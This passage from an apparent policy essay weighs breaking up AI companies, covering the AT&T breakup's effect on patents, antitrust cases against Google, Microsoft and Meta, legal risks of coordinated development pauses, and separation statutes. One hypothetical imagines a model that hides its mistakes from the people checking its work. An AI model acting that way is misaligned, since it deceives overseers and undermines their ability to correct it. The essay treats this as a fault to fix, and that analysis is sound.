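From 1982 to 1990 the yearly number of patents in Bell's fields was 19.0% higher than expected from the comparison fields, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0% to 31.1%. That amounts to about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all US patents. Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase, and nearly two thirds of it came from firms that already had patents. The number of narrow subfields with at least one new patent also rose by 7.0%, as inventors tried more kinds of technology.

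Bell's own successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year (24%) than Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated they would have filed without the break-up. They based this estimate on a weighted mix of patent records from IBM, Kodak and General Electric. In a similar comparison, the successors' heavily cited patents exceeded the estimate by about 16 a year, so the laboratory seems to have dropped mainly its less important work.

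Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies may have started to patent inventions they would once have kept secret. But research spending at the telecommunications companies studied rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, which suggests a real change. The US had also begun to allow software patents in 1981, but when Watzinger and Schnitzer left out patents on software and data transmission, the estimated effect fell only to 16.1%. They found a similar increase, of 14.9%, in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

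These figures are discouraging for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. Separation reduced the incumbent's output, as expected under the speed argument, but increased everyone else's by much more. If a cloud company without its own laboratory rented chips to all laboratories on equal terms, several laboratories might advance faster at once. Bell Labs' president, Ian Ross, said in 1989 that its ideas were becoming products about 30% faster than before the break-up. As a monopoly, AT&T had been able to delay products for much longer. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected people to make fewer calls if the calls might be recorded.

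AT&T hid the answering machine to protect its revenue, and an AI monopoly could likewise hold back a useful safety tool. More competition might also lead to more varied safety research, but the Bell study does not measure this because it counts patents without distinguishing safety devices from other inventions. A slower incumbent and stronger rivals may improve safety if the main danger is that one company suddenly gets far ahead, but probably not if the danger comes from the pace of the whole industry.

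The effect could be smaller in AI than in telephony. Bell's operating companies provided over 85% of local telephone service, and a competitor that could not connect to their lines could not reach its customers. AI laboratories can choose among several large cloud companies, so separation would remove a less serious obstacle. In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), Watzinger and Schnitzer themselves stressed how little evidence exists on break-ups. They would break up a company only if the benefits were substantial and no less costly measure could achieve them.

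### The argument from power

According to the argument about power, a company that owns chips, a cloud business, models and ways of reaching users can escape the checks that competitors and governments place on it. Competitors depend on it for computing, while it can offer its own models to its existing customers. Governments come to rely on its services and face its lobbying. On this view, dividing ownership would restore a check, because no successor company would control everything that the others need.

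Google has all four assets. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis described a "full AI stack" and more than 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app. Tech Policy Press says Google, Microsoft and Amazon control AI infrastructure from chips to cloud, and argues that they use their resources to lock in users and influence regulation.

Yet integration had not kept Google ahead of its competitors. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had better models, although neither owned a large cloud business. Integration may still protect Google's finances, because the leading laboratories need computing and Anthropic has committed to buying much of its computing from Google. Google could therefore earn money from a rival's success and continue to finance its own models.

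Companies without a cloud business try to influence governments too. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Separate companies might sometimes lobby against each other, for instance if a chip company opposed a law that a model company wanted. But the companies created by a breakup would all dislike many of the same safety rules, and each would have its own lobbyists.

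A dispute with the US Defense Department complicates the claim about governments. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees later signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The department then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products, Nolan reported. Anthropic, the only one of these companies to refuse, was not part of a large group, but neither was OpenAI, which signed.

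The government could punish Anthropic partly because the military had other suppliers. Punishing the only company able to run the government's computing systems might be harder, which supports the argument for dividing such a company. But if the danger is that a government will misuse AI, a company strong enough to refuse its orders may be useful. A legislature that weakened every large developer would make them less able to resist bad orders as well as good rules.

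### A single developer with time to slow down

Some people who worry about racing want fewer developers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a joint project of several governments with at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Without close competitors, the developer could slow down during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. Even pausing for a few months at a time could be very valuable, according to the note. A single developer could also delay dangerous uses of AI, and its one set of model weights would be easier to protect than those of several companies.

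A monopoly's managers have more time to work on safety, but they might go just as fast to earn more or to stay ahead of a foreign rival. To build a lead, the Forethought proposal also includes much larger training runs than companies would otherwise carry out. Its author accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop and start.

The obvious danger of having only one AGI is that whoever controlled it could abuse that power, and users, employees and smaller countries would have no other developer to turn to. The Forethought proposal is meant to limit this danger by dividing authority among governments. A private monopoly would need some other check, such as a regulator able to inspect its models and halt its work. The case for consolidation therefore depends on a government strong enough to control an undivided company, while the argument for breaking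 up firms to limit their power assumes that governments will be too weak to do so.

### A fault that takes six months to fix

Suppose Company A's laboratory finishes a new model, then finds that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people who check its work. A proper fix would take six months. The laboratory normally has $25 billion in revenue and $20 billion in costs over six months. If it delays the model, some customers will leave and its revenue for the six months will fall to $12 billion. Its costs will stay the same, so it will lose $8 billion.

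Company A can easily afford this if its other businesses earn $50 billion in the same period. But its chief executive decides when to release the model, and the heads of advertising and cloud computing may have promised it to their customers. The laboratory's safety staff could therefore ask for six months before the release and be given only two.

If the laboratory is a separate company, its own board decides whether to delay its most important product, with nobody from the advertising business there to object. It can pay for the delay if it has $30 billion in cash, but if it has $5 billion, it has to raise another $3 billion from investors while explaining why the product is late.

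If a rival had a similar model almost ready, waiting would be harder for both Company A and the stand-alone laboratory. Suppose the delay permanently reduced the laboratory's $400 billion value by a quarter. The stand-alone laboratory's shares would fall by 25%, but Company A's would fall by only 5%, because the laboratory makes up a fifth of the group's value. The stand-alone laboratory's board and the employees who hold its shares would therefore have a much stronger financial reason to release the model with a partial fix.

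If a regulator knew about the fault and could forbid the release of any model with the same fault, the rival would have to wait too. Fewer customers would leave, and the stand-alone company's board could fix the fault without risking a quarter of the company's value. The company would still need enough cash to last the six months.

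## Antitrust law as a route and as an obstacle

American antitrust law allows a court to break up a company, so the government might be able to divide a large AI firm without a new statute. But the breakup would have to remedy harm to competition, and the case could take many years. Antitrust law also limits agreements between competitors, which affects laboratories that want to merge, share research or pause development together.

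### What a US court must find

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies three main prohibitions in US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Section 2 forbids monopolisation, meaning the use of improper methods to gain or keep monopoly power. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers and acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these laws, and state attorneys general and private companies can also sue.

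To break up a company for monopolisation, the government first has to define a market and show that the company has monopoly power in it, meaning the power to raise prices or keep competitors out. Courts usually infer this from a large and lasting market share. In a 1945 ruling against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough, that 60% or so was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. Having a monopoly is legal in itself, so the government also has to show that the company won or kept its position by shutting out competitors, and not just by selling something better. Finally, the remedy has to fit the unlawful conduct.

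Suppose Company A rents out 35% of the computing power that AI developers buy. A monopolisation case against its cloud business would probably fail at once, because that share is too small and the company's shares of other markets would not count towards it. If the share were 80%, the government would still have to prove unlawful conduct. Refusing to rent chips to a rival laboratory might not be enough, since US courts rarely force a company to deal with its competitors. Paying a chip maker not to supply other cloud companies would be a stronger ground, but the obvious remedy would be to ban the payments. To make Company A give up its AI laboratory, the government would have to show how owning the laboratory contributed to the violation.

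A case about AI models themselves would be even harder, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have strong models and their ranking can change within months.

### The Microsoft appeal

In June 2000 a trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the Windows operating system and one for applications such as Office. A year later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. unanimously agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, mainly by making it hard for a rival web browser, Netscape, to reach users. But the court set the breakup order aside because Jackson had held no hearing on disputed facts about the remedy, had not adequately explained his choice, and had relied on some findings against Microsoft that the court rejected. It also removed him from the case because he had secretly given interviews to reporters.

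The ruling's discussion of causation still matters most. Before breaking up a company, a court should have clear evidence that the unlawful conduct did much to create or maintain the monopoly. Microsoft had gained much of its position lawfully, so a breakup might take away far more than it had gained illegally. The appeals court also noted that most earlier breakups involved companies formed by mergers, which had natural places to divide. Google's AI laboratory only partly fits that pattern, because it combines DeepMind, which Google bought, with Google Brain, which Google built.

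The government dropped its demand for a breakup in September 2001 and settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct, which expired in 2011.

### Google's search monopoly

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search by paying phone makers, browser developers and mobile networks to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026).

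In November 2024 the government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop the payments and share search data with competitors. Google might also have had to sell its Android operating system later if competition did not improve. The government also wanted Google to sell its holdings in AI companies, including Anthropic. This request was the closest a US antitrust case had come to separating a cloud company from an AI laboratory.

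The government dropped its demand about Google's AI holdings in March 2025. It said that a ban on such investments might have unintended consequences in a changing industry, and asked only for advance notice of future investments. Anthropic had told the court in February that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft. *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds*, an article that the AI Now Institute listed on its website in April 2025, blamed the reversal on the push for deregulation. Both explanations may be right, but the demand was also legally weak because Google had protected its search monopoly with default contracts, not with its Anthropic shares.

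In September 2025, Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome or to provide for a later sale of Android. He wrote that the government had "overreached" (reproduced in the casebook *Antitrust*, Picker 2025). He found that Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restrictions, and that the evidence of causation did not meet the standard from the Microsoft appeal. He also thought that a sale would be risky and that AI chatbots were already giving Google new competition. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data, but allowed it to keep paying for default placement.

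His remedy nevertheless covers AI products. Under the final judgment of December 2025, Google cannot require a company to distribute its generative AI products in order to license the Play app store, according to *Judge Issues Judgment Outlining Injunctions In Antitrust Suits Against Google* (Mealey's, 2025). Google also cannot pay a phone maker to carry the Gemini app on condition that the phone maker carries no competing AI product. A court can thus respond to a monopoly in another market by restricting how a company distributes its AI products, without changing who owns the AI business.

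Both the government and Google have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the finding, which would remove the basis for any remedy. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

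### Google's advertising technology and Meta

A second case against Google seemed better suited to a breakup, because the government wanted the company to sell the assets it had used to break the law. Websites use Google's DFP software to manage their advertising space, and its AdX exchange auctions the space to advertisers. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had monopolised the markets for both products and illegally forced websites to use DFP if they wanted full access to AdX. Google had 91% of the market for software like DFP, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026).

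The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX within a year and publish the code DFP uses to choose the winning advertisement. If competition had not returned after three years, Google would have had to sell the rest of DFP too. In September 2026 she refused all of this. PPC Land lists four practical objections:

- There was no obvious buyer, and Microsoft would face an antitrust review of its own.
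- A sale might take three to five years in a market that changes faster than that.
- Appeals would delay any relief.
- Small websites that used DFP free of charge might suffer.

According to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, Brinkema also accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestiture for illegally tying two products together. Montoya, who favoured a sale, pointed out that interested buyers had testified but could not commit before examining AdX. The judge also considered that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising. Her order requires Google to connect its products with competitors' on equal terms for six years, while the government had wanted fifteen.

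The Department of Justice (2026) called the order a significant victory. It stressed that Brinkema had accepted, over Google's objection, that ending the monopoly was a proper aim of the remedy. She thought that rules on conduct could achieve this without a sale. The department was still considering its options in mid-September. In October, Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* referred to an appeal by Google.

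Some of Brinkema's objections would also apply to an AI laboratory, since the AI market changes even faster than the advertising market. A spin-off would at least not require a buyer.

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to make it give up Instagram and WhatsApp. After a trial in 2025, Judge James Boasberg found that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, and he dismissed the case without considering a remedy. By then Facebook and Instagram were competing with TikTok and YouTube for users' time. Meta told the appeals court that posts by friends now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC's appeal to reinstate the case was still pending in October 2026, when MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) appeared.

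The Meta case took about five years to reach a verdict, and the market changed in the meantime. An AI laboratory that led its market when the government sued could easily be third by the trial. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* noted that the two federal agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

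### Danger to the public

Antitrust law would not let a court break up a company solely because its AI model might help someone build a biological weapon. That danger would not show that the company had monopoly power or had shut out competitors.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, when a professional society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and said that only Congress could make an exception on that ground. A government would be using safety to attack a company rather than to defend an agreement, but judges who may not weigh safety against competition when a defendant raises it are unlikely to do so when a government does.

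Danger can still matter in an antitrust case in two ways. First, safety is part of a product's quality, so a monopolist that neglects testing because its customers have nowhere else to go harms them much as it would by raising prices. The government would have to show that unlawful conduct removed the customers' alternatives. Second, danger can affect the details of a remedy after a court finds a violation. For example, Mehta's judgment bars competitors that pose a risk to US national security from receiving Google's search data.

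In a dispute over an AI company, this second use of danger might well work against a breakup. Company A could argue that copying its model weights for two successors would make theft easier. A government mainly concerned about catastrophic risk would therefore do better to ask the legislature for a separation statute, because a legislature can cite that risk as its reason.

### How AT&T was divided

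The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, accusing it of using its control of local telephone lines to keep competitors out of long-distance calls and telephone equipment. The trial began in January 1981. The two sides settled a year later, while AT&T was still presenting its defence. Judge Harold Greene invited public comments, insisted on changes and approved the settlement in August 1982. The new companies created by the settlement began work on January 1, 1984, nearly two years after the two sides settled and more than nine years after the government sued.

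The settlement separated local service, which people still expected to be a monopoly, from businesses where competition was possible. AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones. It kept long-distance service, its equipment manufacturer Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The regional companies jointly owned a new research organisation, Bellcore, which took some of Bell Labs' staff.

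Equipment generally went to whichever side used it most. The settlement forbade joint ownership, so if both sides needed the same building or telephone exchange, one owned it and leased space or capacity to the other. AT&T kept about $34 billion of its roughly $150 billion in assets. Most employees stayed with their existing work, which left AT&T with about 370,000 of its roughly one million staff. Greene's changes gave the local companies the profitable Yellow Pages directories.

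Shareholders kept their AT&T shares and received one share in each of the seven regional companies for every ten AT&T shares they held. All eight companies were listed, so nobody had to estimate what the owners had lost or gained.

The settlement also kept the regional companies out of long-distance calls, equipment manufacturing and information services. They repeatedly asked Greene for exceptions, and he supervised the arrangement until Congress replaced it in 1996. A court that separated a cloud business from a laboratory might spend as long deciding which new products each could sell.

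The AT&T breakup shows that a court can divide a huge company while its service keeps running, and innovation by other companies increased afterwards. But it is a weaker precedent for breaking up an unwilling company. AT&T agreed to the terms, so no appeals court had to decide whether the government had proved its case, and in return AT&T was released from a 1956 settlement that had kept it out of the computer business. AT&T's local telephone companies already had their own managers, accounts and state regulators, whereas Company A's laboratory and cloud business share data centres and staff, and neither has operated alone.

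### Minority stakes and hired teams

Merger law can apply to the ties between cloud companies and laboratories without proof of a monopoly. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of another company's shares. The leading case concerned the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of the carmaker General Motors and sold it paint and fabric. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that the stake, bought about 40 years earlier, gave du Pont an illegal advantage over other suppliers.

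A lower court would have let du Pont keep the shares if it passed the voting rights to its own shareholders, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ordered du Pont to give up the whole stake. The Court called divestiture drastic but also "most effective", and held that hardship to the company was no reason to refuse an effective remedy. Vaheesan therefore cites the ruling against the Google decisions. But the Court was undoing a purchase of shares, which is simpler than dividing a single business.

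Google and Amazon supply a company they partly own, as du Pont did. Their Anthropic shares carry no votes, but even a non-voting stake can weaken competition. Suppose Company A owned 15% of a rival laboratory and won a customer from it worth $100 million in profit to either company. Company A would gain the $100 million, but its share of the rival's profit would fall by $15 million, so it would have slightly less reason to compete.

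Section 7 exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but a supplier that also receives technical information might find it hard to claim this exemption. A separate law requires companies to notify the agencies before large purchases of voting shares, but generally not before purchases of non-voting shares. The agencies might therefore examine a stake like Amazon's only after the purchase, although the du Pont case shows that they can challenge a stake decades later.

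The FTC used its power to demand documents in a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue or profit and, in some cases, consultation rights or exclusive terms. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for laboratories to change supplier, give the cloud companies sensitive information and leave other developers short of computing power and engineers. They did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal. Most of these concerns come from contracts, which a forced sale of shares would not end.

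A company can also obtain much of a laboratory's value without buying shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection continued as a separate company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that merger law applied because the team and its know-how amounted to a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

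In the United States, Section 7 covers purchases of assets as well as shares, so the agencies could make a similar argument. A remedy would be difficult because a court could cancel the licence but could not send the researchers back. If a separation order only stopped Company A from buying shares in its former laboratory, Company A could hire the researchers and license the models instead.

### Structural remedies in Europe

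The European Commission can order a structural remedy without first going to court, although the company can appeal. Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on antitrust enforcement, requires the remedy to be proportionate. The Commission can change a company's structure only if no conduct rule would work equally well, or if an equally effective rule would burden the company more. In practice it has relied almost entirely on fines and conduct rules.

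The Commission may use this power in its advertising case against Google. In September 2025 it fined the company €2.95 billion for much the same behaviour that Brinkema had found illegal. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, indicated that a structural remedy might be necessary. Google offered conduct rules similar to those later ordered in Virginia, and asked the EU courts to annul the decision. The Commission had not chosen a remedy when PPC Land compared the two cases in September 2026.

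The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, provides another route. The Commission can impose a structural remedy if it finds that a company has broken the rules at least three times in eight years and has kept or strengthened its position. Unlike Section 7, the EU's merger rules apply only when a buyer gains control, so a non-voting stake of 14% would normally fall outside them.

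German law has gone further. Since 2023 the competition authority has been able to order a dominant company to sell part of its business, even if the company has broken no law. It can do so only as a last resort, and only if it finds a serious and lasting problem with competition. The company does not have to sell for less than half of an auditor's valuation, and the federal budget covers half of any shortfall from that valuation. If the auditor valued a business at €10 billion and it sold for €6 billion, the state would pay the company another €2 billion.

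### When laboratories cooperate

AI laboratories that want to agree to slow down have to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal *per se* and do not consider any justification for them. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

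A joint pause in development could count as a restriction of output. Felstead examines a plan from *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers would also stop work on similar models until they had adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on what makes them stop:

| Version | What leads to a pause | Antitrust risk |
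|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each laboratory decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | The laboratories promise each other to pause after a failed test | High, because a court could treat the contract as illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each laboratory promises the same auditor to pause if any of them fails | Uncertain, but objective tests and an independent auditor would help |
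| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None from obeying it |

OpenAI made a related promise in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks OpenAI could legally decide on its own to stop competing, but that assisting the other project would probably require an agreement, which might restrict output.

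Other plans carry different antitrust risks. If two laboratories agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more testing, a court could treat the agreement as price fixing. If one agreed to serve only businesses and the other only consumers, they would be dividing the market. Sharing safety research could reveal release dates or pricing plans and make it easier for the laboratories to avoid competing. Under the ruling in the 1978 engineers' case, they could not defend themselves by arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous.

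Much safety work does not involve such agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead considers joint testing and sharing incident reports unlikely to cause serious antitrust problems. Most of this work would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. But a laboratory might avoid even lawful cooperation for fear of an investigation, or of a private lawsuit for three times the damage caused.

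Section 7 of the Clayton Act would apply to a merger of AI laboratories. Suppose five laboratories each had 20% of a market. The US agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 2,000 here. If two of the laboratories merged, the new company would have 40% of the market and the total would rise to 2,800. The agencies' 2023 guidelines would presume this merger illegal, because it raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. Safety benefits would be a weak defense. The Supreme Court held in 1963, when it blocked a merger of two Philadelphia banks, that wider social benefits cannot save a merger that harms competition. Some people worried about racing would like a single private developer with time to slow down, but creating one would probably require its own legislation.

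### Exemptions and government orders

Felstead suggests several ways to protect safety work. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts already judge research joint ventures by the rule of reason. For ventures that notify the government, the Act also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The Act would probably cover joint work on safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

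Another model is a 2015 cybersecurity law, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared information about computer threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or giving assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. Felstead likes the proposal, but "assistance" might not include a promise to pause training. Laboratories would want the statute to mention pauses explicitly, because courts read such exemptions narrowly.

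The agencies could offer some reassurance without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew guidelines that had treated certain collaborations as safe, for example if the companies together had no more than 20% of a market. New guidelines could include a similar provision for AI safety. A laboratory can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Neither would stop a private lawsuit, and the department can change its mind. It might also decline to answer, leaving the laboratory more worried than before.

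A legal order to pause would protect the companies that obey it from antitrust liability, but an informal request from officials would not. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because only Congress could have authorised the scheme. If a president asked five chief executives to agree on a six-month pause, their companies could still face antitrust lawsuits.

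Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might provide the authority a president needs. It allows the government to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participating companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. An AI agreement would have to fit the statute's definition of national defence, and the protection would cover only actions within the approved plan. Laboratories need no exemption to lobby together for a compulsory pause, because the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law does not prohibit joint requests for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition.

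US approval would not protect the laboratories abroad. EU law also forbids agreements that restrict competition. It makes an exception for those that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers benefit and the restrictions go no further than necessary. Laboratories that paused worldwide would have to meet that test or obtain separate protection in Europe.

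## Separation ordered by a special statute

A legislature can separate two businesses because it considers the combination harmful, even if no company has broken the law. Congress did this to banks in 1933, to electricity and gas companies in 1935 and to TikTok in 2024.

| | Banking Act of 1933 | Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 | TikTok law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Taking deposits while dealing in securities | Controlling an electricity or gas utility, presumed from 10% of the votes | Operating an app that a foreign adversary controls; the law named ByteDance and TikTok |
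| Duty | Give up one of the two businesses | Keep one connected utility system and remove needless layers of companies | End Chinese control, or lose US app stores and hosting |
| Deadline | One year | One year after an official order, plus up to one more | 270 days, plus up to 90 more |
| Supervisor | Bank regulators and criminal prosecutors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then a federal court | The President and the Justice Department |
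| Court challenge | No major case against the split itself | Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1946 | Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 |
| Result | Banks chose within about a year; Congress repealed much of the split in 1999 | Registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958 | A joint venture took over in January 2026 |

### Banks choose one business

In the 1920s, large American banks took deposits and also sold shares and bonds to the public, often through affiliated companies. After thousands of banks failed, Congress made every bank choose between the two businesses, without requiring proof that any particular bank had cheated its customers.

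J.P. Morgan & Co. kept its deposit business, and several partners left in 1935 to found Morgan Stanley, a securities firm. Partners who stayed at the bank supplied most of the new firm's capital by buying non-voting preferred shares. The two firms therefore had different managers, but some of the same people profited from both.

The Act also barred banks in the Federal Reserve system from affiliating with a company "engaged principally" in securities dealing. In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that an affiliate could earn up to 5% of its revenue from the forbidden kinds of dealing without being principally engaged in them. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. A bank could then own a large securities firm if the firm did enough permitted business, such as trading government bonds. An AI statute with similar wording might let a cloud company keep its laboratory inside a subsidiary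 that mostly sells office software.

### Utility groups and the power to restructure them

A holding company owns shares in other companies. By the 1920s promoters had stacked utility holding companies on top of one another, so that a small investment at the top controlled power stations across the country. The companies at the top could charge the utilities below them inflated fees.

Section 11 of the 1935 Act required the SEC to break up these groups. Each could keep one integrated system and the businesses that helped it run. It could keep a second system only if that system would lose substantial savings on its own, was in the same or a neighbouring state or country, and did not make the group too large for local management or effective regulation.

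The North American Company was the holding company for some 80 companies in 17 states and Washington, D.C., including a coal mine. The SEC ordered it to keep one utility system and give up the rest. The company replied that it was only a large investor and let local managers run the utilities. In *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence. The company had little need to give orders, because many of the managers had ties to it and it ran the utilities' fundraising. It held less than 20% of the votes in two of its companies, yet the SEC had found that it controlled both.

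North American also wanted to prove that it had committed none of the abuses Congress had described. The Court answered that Congress could act against a harmful type of structure before harm occurred and without proving harm in each case. It did not regard the order as a punishment. It also rejected a claim for compensation, partly because the Act required a fair plan and did not force a hurried sale for cash.

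This reasoning would help defend an AI statute based on a danger that has not yet occurred. But Congress had unusually thorough studies of the utility companies' abuses when it passed the 1935 Act. The evidence that joint ownership of cloud businesses and AI laboratories causes dangerous accidents is much weaker.

The ruling came more than ten years after the Act. Many companies had refused even to register until the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement in 1938. Later in 1946, the Court also upheld the rules on simplifying a corporate group's layers, in *American Power & Light v. SEC*.

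### How a plan became binding

A company could propose its own way of complying. The dissolution of United Light and Power, the subject of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Otis & Co. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1945), went through five steps:

1. In March 1941 the SEC found that the group had too many layers of holding companies and ordered United Light and Power, the top one, to dissolve.
2. The company proposed giving its shareholders its main asset, the shares of a holding company called Railways on the layer below.
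3. The SEC held a hearing and rejected the proposed division as too generous to ordinary shareholders, as the appeals court recounted in *In re Securities and Exchange Commission* (1944). The company changed it.
4. In April 1943 the SEC approved the new plan as necessary to comply with the Act and "fair and equitable" to the people it affected.
5. The SEC asked a federal court in Delaware to enforce the plan. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *In Re United Light & Power Co* (1943), the judge had two questions to answer: whether the plan would achieve the Act's purpose, and whether it was fair and equitable. The Act allowed the court to take possession of a company and appoint a trustee if necessary.

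To be fair and equitable, a plan had to give each class of shareholders the equivalent of the rights it was losing, starting with the class that had the first claim. In an ordinary liquidation, United Light and Power's preferred shareholders would have received up to $98.7 million ($60 million for their shares and $38.7 million in unpaid dividends) before anyone else got anything. The Railways shares were worth less than that, so the ordinary shareholders would have received nothing.

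The SEC instead asked what each class of shareholder could have expected if the company had carried on. It forecast profits of $6.185 million a year. Preferred dividends would take $3.6 million of this, leaving $2.585 million a year for the arrears, which would take about 15 years to pay off. After that, ordinary shareholders might receive dividends. The SEC judged this prospect to be worth 5.48% of the total. Preferred shareholders received five Railways shares for each of their 600,000 shares, or 3 million in all. Ordinary shareholders received one for every 20 of their 3.48 million shares, or about 174,000.

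Otis, an investment firm that held preferred shares, argued that preferred shareholders should get everything. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a change in public policy should not give one class of shareholders a windfall at another's expense. Three justices dissented. The company's charter gave preferred shareholders priority in any liquidation, "voluntary or involuntary", and the dissenters compared the majority's view to refusing to pay out on a life insurance policy because the customer had died of a disease unknown when the insurer wrote it. The Court also applied the majority's approach in *SEC v. Central-Illinois Securities* (1949).

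The same dispute could arise at an AI laboratory. Suppose Company B's investors have the right to take back $150 billion before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and a government dissolves the company when it is worth $140 billion, dividing it into two successors. If this counts as a liquidation, staff with ordinary shares receive nothing for them. Under the *Otis* approach, they would keep a small stake in the successors.

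But the majority in *Otis* stressed that the charter dated from 1929, before anyone could foresee the Act. AI investors already know that politicians are discussing breakups, and can specify in their contracts who gets what if one happens. A statute should therefore state whether it overrides such terms.

### TikTok and the Supreme Court

ByteDance, a private company with operations in China, owned TikTok, a video app with more than 170 million American users. US officials feared that China could force ByteDance to hand over data about those users. The Biden administration spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating safeguards that would have let ByteDance keep the app, but decided they were not good enough. Congress passed the separation law in April 2024.

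Companies that distributed or hosted the app could be fined up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling the app, but only if the President determined that the sale would leave no foreign adversary in control of it and would rule out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance or its affiliates, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos.

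Two days before the deadline, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The Court doubted that the First Amendment's protection of free speech applied, because it had never treated a rule about who controls a company as a direct regulation of speech. It still assumed that the protection applied, because a sale within 270 days was commercially impossible and the law would in practice shut the app down.

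A law that targets particular messages must pass strict scrutiny, a test that is very hard to satisfy. If the law has another aim, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because protecting users' data has nothing to do with what they post. The government also wanted to stop China from secretly changing what Americans saw. The Court did not decide whether that reason was about content, because it thought Congress would have passed the law to protect the data alone.

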